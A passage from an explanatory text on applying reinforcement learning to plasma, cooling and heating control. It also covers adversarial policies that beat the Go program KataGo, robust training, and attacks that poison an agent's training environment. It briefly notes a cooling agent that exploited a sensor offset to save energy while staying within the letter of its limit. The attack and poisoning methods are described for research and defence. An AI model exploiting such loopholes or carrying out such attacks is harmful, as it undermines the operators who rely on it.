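Nobody has proved anything comparable for the TCV policy. Its response to a displacement depends on all its measurements and targets, through hundreds of thousands of parameters. An engineer could calculate its margin near one plasma, but the result might not hold for another shape. Degrave and colleagues say that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For machines that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system.

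A proof for a conventional controller depends on the accuracy of the model it uses. Wai and colleagues found that one common way of calculating the effect of a coil on NSTX-U gave the wrong direction for some parts of the boundary, even though it used the most detailed plasma model. A cruder calculation that ignored the plasma was more accurate. They could find this error because the controller's map lists the effect of each coil separately. For the same reason, they could trace an unwanted vertical wobble to interference between the shape and vertical controllers, and design a correction. Tracey and colleagues could describe how their snowflake policy lost control but could not identify a setting that would fix it.

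Conventional controllers are also easier to adjust. An operator can change a PID setting between shots, but changing a learned policy's behaviour usually means more training. In simulation, a TCV policy trained for a current of 150 kA scored 98.5 out of 100 on its original task, 94.7 at 160 kA and 76.7 at 100 kA. When Tracey and colleagues moved the target position down by 20 cm, the score fell to 33.5, and retraining the old policy seemed to work worse than training a new one from scratch.

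Reinforcement learning may be quicker than conventional methods for creating an entirely new plasma shape. Degrave and colleagues mainly had to change the reward and the starting conditions to produce two separate plasmas. They acknowledge that conventional methods could probably have produced them too, with much more work, but they did not measure how much more work.

Some designs combine learned components with conventional controllers. Adishchev and colleagues use a conventional controller for the fast vertical instability and a learned policy for the slower changes. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a test on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, in which neural networks supplied the virtual circuits for shape control. Engineers can still inspect those circuits and adjust the PID controllers that use them.

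## Cooling large buildings

A building warms up slowly, so an agent can learn to cool it by controlling the real equipment, provided engineers limit what it may try and a conventional controller can take over. The plasma policies learned in a simulator because a mistake can end a plasma experiment within milliseconds. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of learning on real cooling equipment. DeepMind and Google ran it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

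### The cooling plant as a decision process

In a large building, chilled water absorbs heat from the indoor air. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves this heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. If the towers use more power to make the water in the second loop colder, the chillers need less power. The best balance depends on the weather, the number of machines running and the load (the amount of heat to remove).

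Trane's controller uses written rules to determine which machines run and their set points, the target values (such as a water temperature) that simpler controllers maintain. The agent, BCOOLER, replaced the rules' commands with its own. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements, which the engineers had selected from 176. Its 12 actions included setting a temperature between about 4 and 11 °C for each of three chillers, the flow of water to the towers, and the number of pumps and towers in use. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes.

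An agent rewarded only for saving energy could simply switch everything off, so this one also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as the temperature of the water supply. It could check the action limits exactly before acting, but it had to predict the measurements. The fusion researchers had combined several targets in one reward, whereas Luo and colleagues kept the limits separate from the reward because they found it very hard to get specific penalties for breaking them.

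Ten neural networks, trained from different starting weights, predicted the average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each measurement that had a limit. At each step the agent generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of actions. It discarded any combination for which a predicted measurement, plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions, crossed a limit. With a limit of 7.0 °C, for example, it would discard a combination with a prediction of 6.8 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C.

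The agent also used the standard deviation to choose among the remaining actions. Suppose action A has a predicted power of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 5, and action B has 495 with a standard deviation of 20. Normally the agent adds the standard deviation to the predicted power, giving 505 and 515, and takes A, which has the lower total. It explores 5 per cent of the time by subtracting the standard deviation instead, giving 495 and 475, which makes it more likely to try B.

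A 15-minute horizon covers only three decisions, so the agent could not learn, for example, to make cold water at night for the next afternoon. The horizon was also too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours. The engineers wrote new rules for that decision and let the networks make the others. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the learned choices and the new rules.

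### Learning from a controller that rarely varies

The researchers had no accurate simulator of the plant. They had less than a year of records from Trane's controller, which always did the same thing in the same conditions and never changed many of the set points. A network trained on these records could achieve a low average error by predicting energy use from the weather and the load, while making almost no use of the actions. Such a network would be useless for comparing actions.

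To detect this fault, the engineers listed a few dozen relationships that they knew from experience and had confirmed in the records. For example, two chillers used more power than one when the plant had to remove about 700 kW of heat, but less at about 2,800 kW. In each test, the engineers changed one action in a recorded situation and compared the model's predicted effect with the expected one. They used the average result as the main criterion for putting a new model into use. These tests can detect a model's errors only in relationships that engineers already know.

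Removing unhelpful inputs improved the predictions, but the networks did not learn how the number of pumps affected energy use. The researchers then discarded the old controller's records, although they had about ten times as much of that data, and trained only on data collected while the agent was in control. They retrained the networks every day, so each day's policy produced data for the next. At 288 steps a day, the 100 million steps that the racing drone Swift used for its initial training would take about 950 years.

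### Alternating the two controllers

The agent and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days during each three-month trial. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week in turn. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each change, when the building could still reflect the previous controller's choices.

Alternating between the two controllers does not guarantee that they face the same weather, so the researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. Suppose the old controller uses 300 kW in mild hours and 600 kW in hot ones, while the agent uses 270 and 570. If 60 per cent of the agent's hours are mild but only 40 per cent of the old controller's are, the agent averages 390 kW and the old controller 480 kW, an apparent saving of 19 per cent. The real savings are 10 per cent in mild hours and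 5 per cent in hot ones.

The agent saved about 9 per cent of the plant's energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the lower figure for the campus. The agent kept measurements within their limits about as often as the old controller did.

Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for the savings. Energy use is similar in neighbouring hours, so the number of days matters more than the number of hours, and each controller had about 45 days per site. If energy use still varied by 10 per cent from day to day after adjustment for weather and load, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 4 percentage points either side of each saving. If it varied by 20 per cent, the interval would extend about 8 points, and the 9 per cent saving would be barely distinguishable from zero. Because both sites showed savings, chance alone is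 a less likely explanation.

The saving might be smaller over a full year. The trials took place as summer turned to autumn, and the agent saved least in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines ran near full capacity and it had few choices. The researchers also weighted their results by time. If they averaged percentages, mild hours counted too much, because they use less energy. In the example above, with equal numbers of mild and hot hours, the percentages average 7.5, but the total energy saved is 6.7 per cent.

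Trane's rules were a fair baseline because engineers had tuned them before the trial, but they used a fixed temperature for the water returning from the towers. The agent adjusted this temperature and usually made it colder. A rule that varied it with the weather might have achieved part of the saving without any learning.

### Changing equipment and limits stated late

The savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the agent had more data, because they had fixed software faults or because autumn weather left more room for improvement. They couldn't test these explanations, because comparing two versions of the agent would have taken more months of alternation.

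The plant also changed while the agent was learning. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning it restores the efficiency at once. Sensor readings drift, then jump when somebody recalibrates the sensors. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the main supply sensor, and the agent learned to set the chiller 1.1 °C higher to compensate. This saved energy and stayed within the temperature limit, which applied to the main sensor. But the agent could not determine which sensor was right, and if the main one read too low, the water was too warm.

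Building managers could recognise a violation when they saw one, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they gave conflicted, so at times no action was allowed. Others forbade things that the old controller did routinely. The engineers discovered this by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and relaxed these limits with Trane's help. A limit that somebody forgets to state is more dangerous, because the agent keeps running and its software reports no fault.

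The managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks, but they did not have to rely on this because Trane's controller remained the default. An operator had to turn a switch before the plant would accept the agent's commands. Control returned automatically to Trane's controller if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and either company could also take control away from the agent at any time. This kind of fallback suits cooling because temperatures change slowly and a working controller already exists, neither of which is true for a racing drone about to hit a gate.

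### Google's data centres

Google's earlier system, introduced in 2016, recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that it cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some useful practices from the system but found that its recommendations took too much effort to carry out.

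Google then let the system act directly. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use, and the system discarded actions with low confidence estimates. The local control system checked each command against its own limits before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao report that the saving grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. They compared the system with the data centres' past performance rather than alternating it with the old controls, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the saving.

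Gamble and Gao never call this system reinforcement learning, and the economics survey does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. But Luo and colleagues, some of whom also worked at Google, say the core of their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. That is good evidence that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning, but not that the 2016 recommendations did.

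A different Google team used MPC with a learned model to control the fans and water valves on a server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, started without a useful model and varied the controls at random within a safe range for three hours. They fitted a linear model to these data, and the controller used it to make a new plan every 30 seconds. They call this model-based reinforcement learning.

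They also fitted models to two other datasets and ran the plant with each model for about a day. The costs are for power and water, in arbitrary units, at times when temperature and air pressure were close to their targets.

| Data used to fit the model | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 110 |
| A week of the old controllers' records | 118 |
| Three hours of actions that each seemed best at the time | 140 |

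The ranking was the same in all four combinations of water temperature and server load they examined. As in the Trane trial, a small amount of deliberately varied data was more useful than a long record of routine operation.

Cooling cost 6 per cent less under the new controller than under the old PID controllers when both aimed for the same kind of temperature target, and 9 per cent less when the new one directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing a better quantity to control. These figures compare single days of the new controller with one week of the old ones, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate needs longer experiments. Their result also weakens one argument for reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues prefer it to MPC because it needs no detailed physical model of each building, but this MPC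 system didn't need one either. A linear model might work less well for a plant in which whole chillers switch on and off.

### Measured results and vendors' claims since 2025

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report saving 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy in a working commercial data centre. Their policy learned from historical records and then controlled the fans and valves of the air-cooling units. The records covered few kinds of action, so the researchers built physical knowledge into a neural network. They linked each sensor only to nearby sensors and cooling units, and trained the network to make consistent predictions forwards and backwards in time.

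The reward included the power used by fans, which rises with the cube of their speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power. This may be one reason Google's system had advised staff to spread the cooling over more machines.

The reward also included a penalty that rose smoothly as the air in front of the servers approached its temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues report no violation of any safety or operating limit in 2,000 hours of experiments. By the same calculation as for crash-free driving, this result is compatible with a rate of up to about one violation every 28 days.

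The Trane and Google experiments show that an agent can learn on a live cooling system, within tight limits and with another controller ready to take over, although some consider such learning nearly impossible.

Phaidra (2026), a company that sells control software, claims that its reinforcement learning agent reduced temperature overshoots in liquid-cooled AI data centres by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned PID controllers. The agent uses the computers' power consumption to predict heat, whereas conventional controllers, according to the company, respond only after the coolant warms up. A conventional controller could use the same signal, so the comparison does not show how much the learning contributed. The company also says that steadier temperatures will let operators save energy by using warmer water, but this is a prediction, not a measured result.

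*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real use has not kept up with the algorithms. It also criticises studies that report how accurately a model predicts without measuring the energy it saves.

### A factory heating system

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial at a research factory in Darmstadt. The agent controlled a boiler, a heat store and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity. It trained with PPO in a simulator fitted to real data. The table compares the agent with the factory's rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days on the real plant.

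| Measure | Rules, simulator | Agent, simulator | Rules, real plant | Agent, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below the target temperature | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average running time of the gas units | 15.6 h | 4.4 h | 11.2 h | 10.8 h |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

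The agent cut costs by 18 per cent in the simulator but raised them by 4 per cent on the real plant. Three days are too few to establish such a small cost difference, and the runs started at different storage temperatures. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, and since it appeared only on the real plant, the likely cause is the reality gap. The simulator's totals for gas and electricity had been within 5 or 6 per cent of the measurements, but several fitted values had stopped at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that the model or the measurements were wrong.

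A fallback controller took over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left a set range, which was 45 to 85 °C during production. The target for the heat supply was 70 °C, so the agent could miss it by several degrees without triggering the fallback.

The agent had other faults even in the simulator, so a more accurate simulator would not remove them. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, never used the second gas unit and did not exploit changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they had formulated the task. The agent received current prices but no forecasts of prices or demand, so it had little basis for deciding when to store heat. The reward weights may also have done too little to encourage planning for later savings.

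The discount factor, γ, may have added to the problem. With a decision every three minutes, a day contains 480 steps. At γ = 0.99, a saving one day later would count for less than 1 per cent of its value, and γ would have to be about 0.9986 for it to count for half. If γ were too low, even an algorithm that optimised the discounted return perfectly would give too little weight to tomorrow's prices.

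The permitted actions also restricted what the agent could learn. Each heat source could be off or run at one of two temperatures, and the gas units had to run for at least three hours once started. These restrictions made operation steadier, but they may have excluded the best policy. Operators may distrust an agent that runs the plant very differently from the rules they know, even if it performs well.

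Lademann and colleagues did not test their explanations by changing one part of the formulation at a time. Retraining the agent in the same simulator with price and demand forecasts would show whether the lack of these forecasts explains how it uses the heat store, and would not require another day on the real plant.

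## Disturbances and opponents chosen to make a policy fail

The factory's heating agent did badly in conditions that nobody had chosen. A more demanding test is to search for the conditions in which a policy does worst. Researchers call a disturbance or opponent chosen in this way an adversary. If a policy fails in one situation out of 10,000 and situations arise at random, the failures hardly affect its average score, but an opponent who can bring that situation about at will can make the policy fail every time.

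### Where a disturbance enters

A disturbed observation changes what the policy receives but not the state. If a glucose sensor reads 12 mmol/L when the patient is at 6, an insulin agent may give a large dose to someone who needs none. A disturbed action changes what the equipment does after the policy has chosen. For example, a fusion reactor's power supply may apply a different voltage from the one the policy selected. If the sensors work, the policy can measure the result and respond at the next step, whereas a false reading also keeps the policy from detecting the harm it causes.

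A hostile opponent acts within the ordinary rules, without tampering with the sensors or equipment. A driver who knows that a self-driving car always brakes for anyone who edges forward can cut in front of it whenever convenient. Corrupted training data harm the policy earlier, while it is still learning. If someone gives the roads in a driving simulator more grip than any real road has, the policy learns to brake too late, and will do so even with perfect sensors, working brakes and considerate drivers.

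Most early experiments disturbed the policy's observations. The most thorough work on hostile opponents is on the board game Go, where an opponent can only make legal moves.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and KataGo then searches ahead from the current position. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

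Self-play gave some reason to expect such a Go program to have no serious weakness. It already trains the program against an opponent that tries to beat it, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second agent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its parameters. The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played only against the frozen copy and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves.

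Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. The table shows how this new adversary did against the original KataGo, without the passing rule.

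| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. More search clearly helps it against an opponent trained to beat it, but is not a practical defence. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on good home equipment, and the 95 per cent interval for the opponent's win rate still runs from about 58 to 84 per cent.

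The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its wins therefore come from a particular fault in KataGo, not from greater skill at Go. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

### The ring-shaped group

The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring and doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated probability of winning is above 99 per cent. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

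The error is therefore in the value estimate, which the program uses to compare moves. Looking ahead only partly corrects it, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. TD-Gammon may have had similar errors in positions that never arise between experts. An opponent has found how to reach positions where KataGo makes such errors.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but an ordinary player as weak as the adversary would expect to win no games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage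 with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Defences against a fixed and a changing opponent

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games when the program used 4,096 visits.

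In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether a more thorough defence would last. They tested later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more such positions. They also ran nine rounds of training, each time teaching KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then teaching the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Finally, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They trained new adversaries against each finished program. The 27 per cent in the table comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

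| Program | Attack | Visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
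| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

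KataGo's developers added positions from both December attacks to its training data in February 2024, but the May network still lost most of its games to an attack that used a larger, oblong ring. In the nine rounds, the program, with 256 visits, also soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it trained against but remained vulnerable to the next. To a human player, the variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to answer.

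The nine rounds gave some protection at high visits. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, whereas the first ring adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visits too.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to test whether the ring attack works because KataGo uses a convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer program reached the level of top human players, but it also lost to the ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. The researchers suspect self-play instead, because a program playing against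 a copy of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Training a driving policy through self-play could leave similar gaps.

The gift adversary took 6 per cent as much computing as the program it beat, and the final adversary of the nine rounds took 26 per cent. Both figures count all the training that taught KataGo to play Go as part of the defender's computing. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Stopping a known attack therefore takes little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might stop them all. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are studying it, since all these adversaries relied on an opponent that did not change.

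### Newer Go networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The mixed network also played better Go than a purely convolutional one. But the 24 games are fixed, and the earlier defences had also done well against fixed attacks. A newly trained adversary would be a much harder test.

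KataGo has changed since 2024. Its training site lists a very strong new network from April 2026. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, says that a transformer version misreads complicated fights less often. Neither improvement shows that the weakness is gone, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer program had it too. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

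### Training for the worst allowed disturbance

The nine rounds are one version of a general method called robust training. Ordinary training maximises the expected return J(π) of a policy π. Robust training assumes that an adversary will add a disturbance δ, for example to each action, and looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case:

max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ), where |δ| ≤ ε at every step

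The designer chooses ε (epsilon), which here is a limit on size rather than the probability of a random action. When ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

Suppose two policies have the following returns.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Worst allowed disturbance | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Ordinary training selects A because 10 is more than 8, while robust training selects B because 6 is more than 2. B scores 2 points less than A in every run in which nothing goes wrong.

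The choice between A and B depends on how often the disturbance occurs. If it occurs in a share q of runs, A averages 10 − 8q and B averages 8 − 2q, so B is better only if q is above one third. For a natural fault that affects one run in a hundred, A averages 9.92 and B 7.98. An opponent who can cause the disturbance at will makes q equal to 1, and B then averages 4 points more than A. The worst-case objective therefore suits an opponent better than it suits a rare fault, provided the return already counts the full harm of a failure.

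Robust training also differs from domain randomisation, which optimises the average over many simulators. When the delivery robot's simulated fall probability varied between 0 and 0.12, the short route was worth 8.2 on average and the long route 8, so the robot wrongly took the short one. Robust training would assume the worst fall probability, 0.12, at which the short route is worth 10 − 30 × 0.12 = 6.4. The robot would then take the long route, which is right for the real floor but would be too cautious for a much safer one.

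### Gains and costs in simulation

Finding the worst disturbance usually means training a second agent, which needs extra experience. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid this by building the worst case into the value update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′. The update assumes that the worst permitted error will alter that action, and repeating the update extends this assumption to all later steps. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of their method converges to the best policy for the worst case. With neural networks, the program can only approximate the worst δ, so the proof does not apply.

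Their practical version also keeps an ordinary critic and gives each critic a weight. With a weight w on the undisturbed return, policy A above scores 2 + 8w and policy B scores 6 + 2w, so A is chosen only when w is above 2/3. The two critics' updates to the policy's parameters can also conflict, in which case the program removes the conflicting part of each. Nie and colleagues report that policies became more robust to several kinds of action disturbance without losing undisturbed performance or needing more data. The trade-off in the two-policy example is therefore not inevitable. An ordinary policy may be fragile merely because nothing in its training discouraged fragility, and it can then be made more robust with little loss of undisturbed performance.

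A second agent that supplies the disturbances can be too strong for the policy to learn anything. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulated two-legged robot in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. An unrestricted adversary kept knocking the robot over, so the robot spent much of its training close to the ground and hardly moving. The researchers therefore reduced the adversary's reward for attacking when the robot was already close to falling. This gave higher and steadier returns than an adversary that ignored the robot's condition. Stronger attacks when the robot was close to falling made training unstable.

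Wu and colleagues also found that the two critics in soft actor-critic (SAC) disagree more under attack. Like TD3, SAC uses the lower estimate, so if one critic gives 7 and the other 3, it learns from the 3, even if the true value is 5. A penalty on large disagreements reduced this error. They report better performance and robustness than earlier methods, but they compared the three kinds of adversary using five training runs for each. Their method also requires the designer to specify which conditions are risky. This is easy for a walking robot, where a low torso is one such condition, but much harder for a patient.

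Most such tests use simulated robots, and they measure how well a policy withstands the kind of disturbance its designer allowed for. A policy that withstands motor errors may still fail when a sensor gives a false reading.

### Corrupted training

Robust training assumes that the training environment is sound. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) consider an attacker who changes a property of that environment, such as the friction of a surface, so that the agent learns a policy the attacker wants. In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) show that an attacker can also determine what an agent learns by tampering with its actions during training.

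Xu and colleagues propose a way for a damaged agent to recover. Many separate systems, such as the cars in a fleet, contribute to a shared model of how their environments work. Before use, the damaged agent takes a few steps in the real environment, adjusts the shared model to fit them and corrects its policy by practising in the adjusted model. In a simulated grid world, policies recovered after two episodes. The method also worked for balancing a pole on a cart. It relies on a secure shared server, and an attacker who corrupted that server could mislead every agent that used it. The agent also has to act in the real environment before its policy is sound, which could be dangerous in a car.

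Training data can be faulty even without an attacker. The sepsis records leave out some of the reasons for doctors' decisions, and two of the cooling plant's temperature sensors disagreed. An agent that could detect a change in the environment might recover from some of these faults, but it would still lack any information that nobody recorded.

### Hospitals and reactors without an opponent

An obvious objection is that a hospital or a reactor has no opponent. The original ring adversary trained for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, against a program that never adapted to it. Nobody could practise like that on patients or on a plasma. An attacker with access to the equipment would also have simpler methods. Someone able to falsify a patient's glucose readings, for example, could probably change the insulin dose too. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument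 about another team's experiment from the same period, which added moves directly to the Go board. They argue that anyone able to force KataGo's moves could just make it resign.

One reply is that a search for the worst case also finds natural faults. Nie and colleagues list control errors, outside disturbances and the reality gap among the causes of disturbed actions, and none of these needs an attacker. KataGo's history supports this reply. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings until a trained adversary found it. But this history also supports the objection, because the weakness did little harm until an opponent steered games towards it.

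For a reactor or an insulin pump, the reply is convincing if the search covers only faults that could really occur, such as sensor errors within the range engineers have measured, late commands or a meal the patient forgot to report. A policy that fails under a combination of these faults needs correcting, whether or not anyone would cause them on purpose. But the search can combine only the faults its simulator represents. It would not have found the racing drone's overloaded accelerometer unless someone had included that limit in the simulator.

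A search for failures also does not measure how often they would occur in ordinary use. It may take an hour to find a crash that random driving would produce once in millions of kilometres, so engineers need other data to decide whether the fault justifies a more cautious policy. An unsuccessful search does not prove that a policy is safe, either. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three of the adversaries did rather poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, which made those programs look robust. The final adversary beat all three programs, even when the programs searched extensively.
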